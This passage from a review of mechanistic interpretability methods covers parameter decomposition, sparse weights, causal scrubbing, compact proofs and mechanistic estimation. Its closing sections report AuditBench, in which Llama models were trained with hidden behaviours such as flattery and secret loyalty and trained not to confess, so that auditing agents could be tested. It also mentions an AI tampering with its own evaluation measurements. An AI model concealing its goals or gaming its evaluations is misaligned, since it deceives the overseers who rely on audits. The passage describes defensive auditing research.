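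Another pair of components detects phrases such as "it is" and "it seems". One responds to linking verbs and the other to the word "it". The detector is crude, because it also connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

This layer uses 15 components at the receiving position and 48 at the supplying position, which makes only 720 pairs. The strength of each pair depends on the head and the distance between the two positions, but hardly on the text. A global list of what drives attention therefore looks feasible for this layer, unlike a list of all pairs of features. Bushnaq and colleagues studied only a few pairs and did not trace how later layers use the information these pairs move.

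### Six components or 150?

The same model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the components behind this prediction in two ways. They first switched on only the selected components, then let an adversary switch the others back on to any degree.

| Search | Components found | Probability of "her" with the others off | Probability with the adversary |
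|---|---|---|---|
| Without the adversary | 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
| With the adversary | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The circuit of six components is easy to interpret. One path carries the information that "princess" is female to the position of "lost", and another responds to the verb and makes pronouns more likely. The circuit also works for "The lady lost". But it gives "her" a higher probability than the full model does, because most of the components that favour other words are switched off. When the adversary switches some of them back on, the probability of "her" drops sharply.

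This matters for circuit research in general because many methods only check that a circuit works when the rest of the network is turned off. Bushnaq and colleagues believe the same problem affects a large share of published circuits.

The circuit of 150 components is more faithful, but that is a lot of components to interpret for one word from a small model, and the researchers did not try to understand them all. A similar search for "The prince lost" found 160 components, including 95 of the 150 at the same positions. The two prompts differ by only one word, but circuits made of neurons recur much less across prompts.

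### An edit by hand

Changing a component is another way to test what it does. In the third layer, several components respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". Bushnaq and colleagues changed one of these components' output direction so that it promoted the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as ":o".

Bushnaq and colleagues compared this manual edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. With ten training examples, LoRA had fewer side effects than the manual edit on the text around emoticons, but more on other text. With 947 examples, LoRA had fewer on both. They also picked this case because only a few components seemed to be involved. The edit therefore shows that they understood one component well enough to change its effect, but not that manual editing is better than LoRA.

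### How much robustness is enough?

An adversary given more search steps finds much more damaging combinations. The table gives the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the decomposed model's.

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave every token the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so after 160 steps the predictions are far worse than assigning equal probabilities, although the adversary changed only components that the model supposedly didn't need. The adversary also had to use the same strengths for all 128 test passages, so it could not tailor them to any one passage.

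Requiring complete robustness would be too strict. Unused components still cause a little interference, so a decomposition could fail the test even if it had found the right mechanisms. Suppose 10,000 unused components each shift an output by 0.001, half upwards and half downwards. The shifts cancel when all the components are on, and disappear when all are off. But an adversary that switches off only the downward ones moves the output up by 5.

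Bushnaq and colleagues have not settled how much robustness is enough. They suggest asking which ablations people would realistically perform, and on which inputs. That standard is sensible for planning an edit but too weak to support a claim that the network never does something.

They also say it is unclear whether the current decomposition is robust enough for explanations to be combined. The union condition requires less than full robustness, because it concerns only combinations of components that are actually needed for other inputs. They suggest steering the adversary towards such combinations, which would test the condition more directly.

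### Cost and narrow domains

A full decomposition takes a lot of computation. The importance function for the four-layer model is an eight-layer transformer whose layer sizes imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. This transformer is also the only complete record of when the model needs each component. People have to infer those conditions from examples and short labels, so part of the global explanation is contained in another network that nobody has explained.

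Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, reduce the computation needed by splitting up only the mechanisms that act on inputs from a narrow domain. They put everything else in each matrix into one large leftover component. They also train on ordinary text, with the leftover components switched on, so that the small components don't have arbitrary effects outside the domain.

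They tried this on CSS, the language that sets the layout of web pages. It took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and produced 1,638 components. A model made only of these components matched the original fairly closely on CSS and did badly on every other language they tested.

Vigouroux and Sharkey also checked whether the explanation of two prompts together is made up of the explanations of each. They decomposed the four-layer model for "import numpy as", for "import pandas as", and for both together. Of the 77 components in the joint decomposition, 69 closely matched components from the separate decompositions. Of these, 18 matched components only from the first prompt's decomposition, 19 only from the second's, and 32 from both.

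This is encouraging, but the same two prompts activate 1,708 components in the full decomposition. On such a narrow domain, the method can merge mechanisms that always act together. An explanation of these two prompts may therefore not fit directly into an explanation of the whole model.

The researchers' strongest evidence comes from a model with 12 layers and 85 million parameters, not counting the token vectors. They picked two pairs of components and swapped the output directions within each pair. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", while its predictions on most other text hardly changed. The training objective doesn't reward components for still working after such a swap, so the result supports the view that these components do what they appear to do.

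Redundant mechanisms remain a problem for every version of the method. If two mechanisms can each do the same job and the importance function marks the first as needed, the second can be removed in any combination. The penalty on importance therefore favours marking the second as unneeded, even if the network uses both. Vigouroux and Sharkey built a small model with two attention layers, either of which could copy a number alone, and their decomposition missed many of the components involved. They also found preliminary signs of the problem in the CSS decomposition.

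All these models are far smaller than the leading language models. Vigouroux and Sharkey estimate that full decomposition would have to scale up by several orders of magnitude to handle models of that size.

### Networks with mostly zero weights

Researchers can also train a network to be easier to read. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao et al., 2025) forces most of a transformer's weights to zero during training. The remaining weights form compact circuits for particular behaviours, and the model keeps some of its ability to predict text. Drori (2026) trained a sparse model on simple stories, along with an ordinary "dense" model of the same design.

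In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether people can understand single weights in these models across the whole range of training text. They took a random sample of weights from the MLPs, set each one to zero in turn, and recorded where the predictions changed most. For each weight, a language model then wrote up to 100 short programs, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'", to predict those places.

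To score a program $p$, they removed the weight everywhere except where $p$ said it mattered, and measured how much of the damage this undid:

$$\text{recovery}(p) = 1 - \frac{L_p - L_0}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_0}.$$

Here $L_0$ is the original loss, $L_{\text{removed}}$ is the loss without the weight, and $L_p$ is the loss with the weight restored only where the program $p$ holds. A second test restored the weight only where $p$ does not hold, which should undo very little of the change in loss caused by removing it. A weight counts as explained if the first test undoes at least 75% of that change and the second at most 25%. The program must also hold at no more than half of all positions, since one that always holds would undo the whole change without explaining anything.

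Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0004. If restoring it at the predicted places leaves a rise of 0.00005, the recovery is 87.5%. If restoring it everywhere else leaves a rise of 0.00036, the recovery is only 10%, so the weight passes.

| Model | Explained on one new sample of text | Explained reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 35.3% | 15.0% |
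| Sparse, simple stories (Drori) | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories (Drori) | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70M) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These percentages exclude weights that are exactly zero, which make up about 98% to 99% of the weights in the sparse models. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report a range of 12% to 31% in their abstract, but the share is 15% or less under the strictest test. The rates also varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the programs, although the order of the four models stayed the same. The difference between sparse and dense models is therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

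The programs predict when a weight matters, but not what it contributes. Most only check for particular tokens. Still, they can add detail to a neuron's description. For example, one neuron in the Python model responds to numbers, and its nine nonzero input weights include separate ones for numbers with one, two and three digits.

Drori warns in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* that the small circuits in weight-sparse models can be easy to read and still misdescribe what the model does. The six-component circuit for "her" has the same weakness in a dense model. In both cases, researchers need to check what happens when other parts of the network are turned back on.

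Sparse training avoids the work of decomposing a network and the doubt about whether the components are real, because its units are the weights themselves. But it explains a new, less capable network rather than one people already use. Decomposition works on existing networks, but so far only small ones. The near-zero rates for dense models suggest that single weights are the wrong units for those models. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim hope to apply their test to dense models once someone finds better units, and parameter components are one candidate.

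## Testing a claim about the whole network

Anyone who makes a global claim should test it in ways that could prove it wrong. The weakest test compares the explanation's predictions with the network's outputs on new inputs. Stronger tests change activations inside the network, or prove a bound that holds whatever the unexplained parts of the network do.

### Agreement on new inputs

Suppose someone studies the example network only on inputs that are exactly 0 or 1. They might conclude that it computes

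$$x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2,$$

which is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. More tests of the same kind will never refute this formula, and it even matches the network along all four edges of the unit square. Everywhere inside the square it is too high, by 1/2 at the centre and by 1/6 on average. Only a test on shifted inputs, meaning inputs from a different distribution, reveals the mistake.

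Studies of the name-completion task IOI had found that L10H7, an attention head in GPT-2 Small, lowers the score of the correct name. That result is equally consistent with the head working against correct answers and with it suppressing any earlier word that the model is about to repeat. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examined the head on OpenWebText, an open replica of GPT-2's training data, where the two descriptions predict different behaviour. After "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", for example, the model tends to predict "Adobe" again. The head lowers the score of "Adobe", which makes the correct word, "passwords", more likely.

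A claim about one network can also be tested on another. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, searched four sizes of Pythia model, each trained from nine random starting points, for attention heads that attend to the preceding token. These heads consistently appeared after about 2 billion tokens of training, but their positions in the model varied much more than their timing. A claim that names a particular head may therefore hold for only one network, even if every similar network has a head that does the same job.

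Agreement on every possible input would still leave the mechanism open, as the formula $\max(x_1, x_2) - \min(x_1, x_2)$ does for the example network.

### Causal scrubbing

To test a claim about mechanism, researchers have to intervene inside the network. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, introduced a general procedure for this. Researchers draw one diagram of the model's computation and a simpler one of their explanation, then match each node of the explanation to a part of the model. If the explanation is correct and two inputs give a node the same value, the matching part's activations on those inputs should be interchangeable. For example, if a part of the model only checks whether the first number is above 3, its activation on (5, 6, 7) should work just as well when the input is (8, 0, 4).

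The program makes as many of these swaps as the explanation allows:

1. Pick a random reference input.
2. Work backwards from the output. For each part of the model that the explanation includes, pick another random input that gives the matching node the same value. Compute the part's activation from that input, and apply the same rule to everything that feeds into it.
3. For the parts that the explanation leaves out, use activations from an unrelated random input.
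4. Compare the final output with the correct answer for the reference input. Repeat this many times and average the loss.

The score is the share of performance that survives:

$$\text{recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}},$$

where $L_{\text{model}}$ is the normal loss, $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ is the loss after the swaps, and $L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss when the correct answers are in random order.

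For the example network, with squared error as the loss, three explanations of the hidden neurons get these scores:

| What the two neurons represent, according to the explanation | Loss after the swaps | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Which input is larger | 1/9 | 0% |
| Which input is larger, and whether they differ by more than one half | 1/27 | 67% |
| Which input is larger, and by exactly how much | 0 | 100% |

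The first explanation is true but incomplete, and it recovers nothing because the output depends on the size of the difference. The third gets a full score, but in a finite random sample it would do so without really being tested, because no two points would have exactly the same difference and the program could only swap each activation for itself. Redwood Research lists this as a limitation, along with the method's failure to swap activations that are only approximately equivalent.

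Redwood Research tried the procedure on a small transformer that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. The basic claim was that two attention heads check that the string starts with an opening bracket and has as many opening as closing ones, while a third checks the nesting. Adding a claim about how the first two heads get their information gave a score of 88%, and adding one about the third instead gave 84%. All the claims together scored 72%. The fuller explanation scored lower because it allowed more swaps, so a score means little unless we also know how specific the explanation is.

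The other test was on induction heads, which continue repeated text, in a two-layer language model. The usual simple account of these heads recovered only 35% of performance. The recovered share rose to 86% after the researchers let the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and added several other paths for information.

A high score can still be misleading. If two properties always occur together in the data, scrubbing cannot show which one the network uses. In the lending example, an explanation based on postcode would score as well as one based on income. Scrubbing can also overrate an explanation that ignores inhibition. L10H7 suppresses the correct name on IOI prompts. If an explanation leaves this head out, scrubbing scrambles the head's activations, and the explanation can appear to account for more of the model's performance than it does.

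Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, wrote a few months later that he was confused about what the percentages meant. He would have been inclined to accept an explanation that scored 95%, but he did not know whether lower-scoring ones were nearly right or useless.

### What to put in place of an activation

The score also depends on what replaces an activation. Redwood Research used activations from other inputs because zeros and averages can put a model in a state it never normally reaches. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, object that an activation from another input does two kinds of damage. It deletes information about the current input, and it inserts false information about a different one. They call the second effect "spoofing". To reduce it, they replace the activation with whichever constant gives the lowest average loss:

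$$a^* = \arg\min_a\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[L(M(x; a), M(x))\big],$$

where $M(x)$ is the model's normal output and $M(x; a)$ is its output with the activation fixed at $a$. No replacement that is independent of the input can do better, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants and its loss is the average of theirs.

The differences are easy to calculate for neuron $h_2$ of the example network:

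| Replacement for $h_2$ | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Its value on another random input | 0.111 |
| Zero | 0.083 |
| Its average | 0.056 |
| The best constant | 0.056 |

Here the best constant is the average, because the output is linear in $h_2$ and the loss is squared error. In GPT-2 Small, the average usually isn't the best constant. On IOI prompts, for the median attention head or MLP, using zero did nine times as much damage as using the best constant. Activations from other prompts did almost six times as much damage as the best constant, and the average did three times as much.

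Li and Janson's method seems better for measuring how much information a component contributes. Substituting activations from other inputs is a harsher test of an explanation, but a fair one, since the explanation implies that the substitution should be harmless. Neither method tests the worst case. In the decomposed language model, the six-component circuit for "her" failed only when an adversary chose which other components to switch back on.

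### One attention head on ordinary text

McDougall and colleagues used ablation to measure how much of the behaviour of the attention head L10H7 they had explained across all of OpenWebText, rather than on one task. In their account, earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, and the head attends to the earlier occurrence and then lowers the word's score.

They first checked the last two steps by examining the model's weights. When the head attends to a token, that token should be among those it suppresses most, and it was in the top ten for 84.7% of GPT-2's vocabulary. The head should also attend most strongly to the token that the model is currently predicting. In a simplified setting with one token at each position, it did so for 95.7% of the vocabulary.

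Next, they removed everything the head does except copy suppression. They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part of that output that lowered the token's own score. They replaced the rest with averages. If $D_{\text{kept}}$ is the average KL divergence between the model's normal predictions and those with only copy suppression left, and $D_{\text{mean}}$ is the divergence when the head's whole direct effect is replaced by its average, then

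$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{mean}}} = 76.9\%.$$

On the 1% of text where the head matters most, the figure was 88.1%.

McDougall and colleagues believed in 2023 that this was the most comprehensive account yet of any component's role in a language model. Their test covers ordinary text and includes the head's effect on the output, so it goes well beyond collecting the texts that activate a unit most. However, they do not explain exactly when copy suppression happens or how strong it is. The ablated model still takes both from the real head, so the 76.9% figure measures how much of the head's effect has the form they describe. A person with only the written description would predict less of the effect. The account also covers only one of the model's 144 attention heads.

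The description did help explain why later parts of the model partly compensate when researchers ablate the three main heads that copy the correct name in IOI. Copy suppression predicts some of this effect, because once nothing copies the name, L10H7 has nothing to suppress. L10H7 and a similar head accounted for 39% of the compensation. This evidence is valuable because the explanation predicted the result of an intervention that nobody had used to build it.

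### Turning an explanation into a proof

An ablation experiment covers only the replacements that someone tries. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead used explanations to prove lower bounds on accuracy. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, which is few enough to check them all and compare the bounds with the true accuracy.

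In these models, the head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies whatever it attends to. Attention depends very little on the order of the numbers or on which number comes last.

Each proof has two parts. One is a program $C$ that calculates a number from the weights. The other is a mathematical argument that for any weights $\theta$,

$$C(\theta) \leq \text{accuracy of the model with weights } \theta.$$

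Running the program on a trained model then gives a guaranteed bound. The proof's length is roughly the number of operations the program needs. Where the explanation gives no information about part of the model, the proof has to assume the worst possible behaviour, which Gross and colleagues call "pessimal ablation".

Understanding the model reduces the number of cases to check. For the sequence (10, 50, 20, 30), the correct answer is 50. Gross and colleagues prove that the model answers correctly if it does so on certain simpler sequences with the same largest and last numbers, such as (10, 50, 10, 30) and (20, 50, 20, 30). These contain at most three different numbers, so there are far fewer of them. Still shorter proofs rely on the model giving little attention to all sufficiently small numbers, and check only the worst case among them.

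| Proof | Proven accuracy, average over 151 models | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Check every sequence | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Check only simpler sequences | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Treat small numbers together | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding worst cases | 34.9% | 2 million |

Finding the worst case for each part of a model separately can make a bound much too low. Suppose one part contributes 0 when a token is small and 10 when it is large, while another does the reverse. The total is always 10, but adding the two minimums gives 0. The third proof in the table reduces this problem by first moving the average contribution of one part into the other, which is why its bound is twice the last one.

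Better explanations also gave tighter bounds for proofs of the same length. Some of the proofs treat attention as depending only on the size of the number attended to. The closer this was to being true of a model, the higher the model's guaranteed accuracy tended to be. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a general way to grade mechanistic explanations. The bound reflects how accurate an explanation is, and the length of the proof reflects how simple it is. Both measures are necessary because the brute-force proof has a perfect bound but requires no understanding.

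A proven bound on accuracy is also a claim about the average input. A guarantee of 95.3% would still hold if the model failed on nearly 800,000 sequences, and it does not identify them.

The main obstacle to proving claims about larger models is that errors build up from part to part. When Gross and colleagues approximated several weight matrices separately, each error was small, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel in practice. Their models also had no MLPs, and the proofs gave no qualitatively new insight into how the models work.

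### Estimates without guarantees

One response is to give up the guarantee and assume that unexplained errors behave like random noise. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, now looks for *mechanistic estimates*. These are calculations of a network's average behaviour that use its structure instead of generalising from sampled outputs.

The example network shows the basic idea. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ has mean 0 and variance 1/6. If we pretend that it follows a normal distribution, the average output is

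$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{6}} \times \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}} \approx 0.326,$$

which is close to the true value of 1/3. A random sample would need nearly 1,000 points to typically come as close. But the same approximation implies that the inputs differ by more than 1 about 1.4% of the time, which is impossible. A good estimate of an average can come with a bad estimate of a rare event.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, 2026) correct such approximations by also tracking *cumulants*. The first two kinds are means and covariances, and the higher ones measure departures from a normal distribution. Their algorithm starts with the cumulants of the inputs and updates them layer by layer through to the output. For networks of width $n$ and fixed depth, they prove that the best version needs about $n$ times less computation than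 sampling for the same accuracy, if the required error is small enough. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, but in experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the algorithm sometimes needed over a hundred times less computation than sampling.

Mechanistic estimation has an even larger advantage over sampling for rare events. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports errors below 30% for some probabilities that are 100 times too small to measure by sampling with similar computation. This could matter for claims that a model never does something.

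However, all these networks had random weights. Training can create departures from a normal distribution that the algorithm doesn't track, and ARC hopes to supply some form of "advice" that identifies them. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example of how such structure could help. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is $10^{-18}$. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, while observing the catastrophe directly would take about $10^{18}$. The difficulty is establishing that the conditions are independent.

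Progress on trained networks is still at a very small scale. ARC's *AlgZoo*, from January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC concentrated on those that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence:

| Parameters | Length of the sequence | Accuracy | Did ARC understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | over 99.99% | Yes |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less |
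| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No |

ARC's standard for full understanding counts the coincidences an explanation leaves unexplained. For the smallest network, the explanation relies on 18 yes-or-no facts about the weights, at one bit each, and on two pairs of coefficients that agree to within 1 part in 2,048, at 11 bits per pair. The total is 40 bits. ARC considers it plausible that training had to select the weights about that precisely, which would leave nothing more to explain.

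In the 432-parameter network, ARC worked out what several neurons do. One approximately stores the largest number so far, excluding the latest, and others compare the latest number with the maximum of various earlier ones. ARC used the idea to build a larger network by hand that is 99% accurate. But most of the remaining neurons had dense connections that ARC could not explain, and it could not estimate the trained network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. In the talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (August 2026), Hilton still described this goal as surprisingly difficult for models of this kind.

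### Finding a planted flaw

An explanation can also be judged by its usefulness. If it captures something important about a model, someone who has it should be able to find or fix problems that testing only the outputs would miss. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a large experiment of this kind in *AuditBench*, though with partial tools rather than complete explanations.

Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country, or opposition to AI regulation. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations, and half from documents describing it. They also trained every model not to confess, using one of two methods.

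An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent always had ordinary chat access and, in most conditions, one other tool. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs.

| Additional tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
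| Writing the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply that the agent has begun, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Steering activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools all worked without access to the model's internals. Tools that used the internals helped on some of the easier models, raising the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average among those that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on the corresponding models that had learned from conversations, and sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model.

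This is good evidence that seeing inside a model doesn't automatically make an auditor more effective. It is weaker evidence about what the tools reveal. Some of them produced useful clues in separate tests, but the agent didn't use those tools enough, couldn't separate the clues from noise, or failed to turn them into a correct guess. A more capable investigator might do better with the same evidence. Planted behaviours may also differ from flaws that arise in normal training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that training on documents can leave traces that are unusually easy to read from a model's activations.

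Editing is another test of usefulness. For example, Vigouroux and Sharkey made a swap that caused a model to complete "import numpy as" with "pd". But the components were easy to identify, and the researchers knew in advance what they wanted to change, whereas an auditor usually does not know what the flaw is.

### How complete must an explanation be?

Researchers disagree about whether to aim for complete explanations. ARC describes this as a debate between "ambitious" and "pragmatic" visions of the field. Ameisen and colleagues want units and connections that hold for every input, though their attribution graphs mostly explain single prompts. ARC thinks researchers on the ambitious side have spent too much effort on partly understanding enormous models and too little on fully understanding slightly complicated ones. If researchers cannot fully explain a network with 432 parameters, they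 are far from fully explaining a language model with billions.

Shlegeris draws the opposite conclusion from similar evidence. In a later review of causal scrubbing, he wrote that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model, and that he didn't expect anyone to. Redwood Research had stopped working on interpretability a few months after the original results. He thinks researchers who use a model's internals should judge their methods by how well they perform on practical tasks, such as detecting when an AI has tampered with the measurements used to evaluate it. Another researcher replied that explanations of small networks that do modular arithmetic had held up well under causal scrubbing, but this doesn't contradict his point about larger models.

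ARC's solution is to seek complete explanations without requiring that people understand them. The explanations could be as large and unreadable as the network, as long as an algorithm can use them to estimate how often something goes wrong. That would be enough for a developer who needs to know the probability of a catastrophe, but it would not provide the readable account that Ameisen and colleagues want.

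The pragmatic case is strongest when the task is to find a flaw. An auditor who discovers a secret loyalty and confirms it by experiment has succeeded, even if they understand almost nothing else about the model. The case is much weaker when the auditor finds nothing. The investigator in AuditBench often failed to identify hidden behaviours in models that had them, so a failed search is poor evidence that a model has none. To rule out a flaw, the auditor would need to know what the unexplained parts of the model can do.
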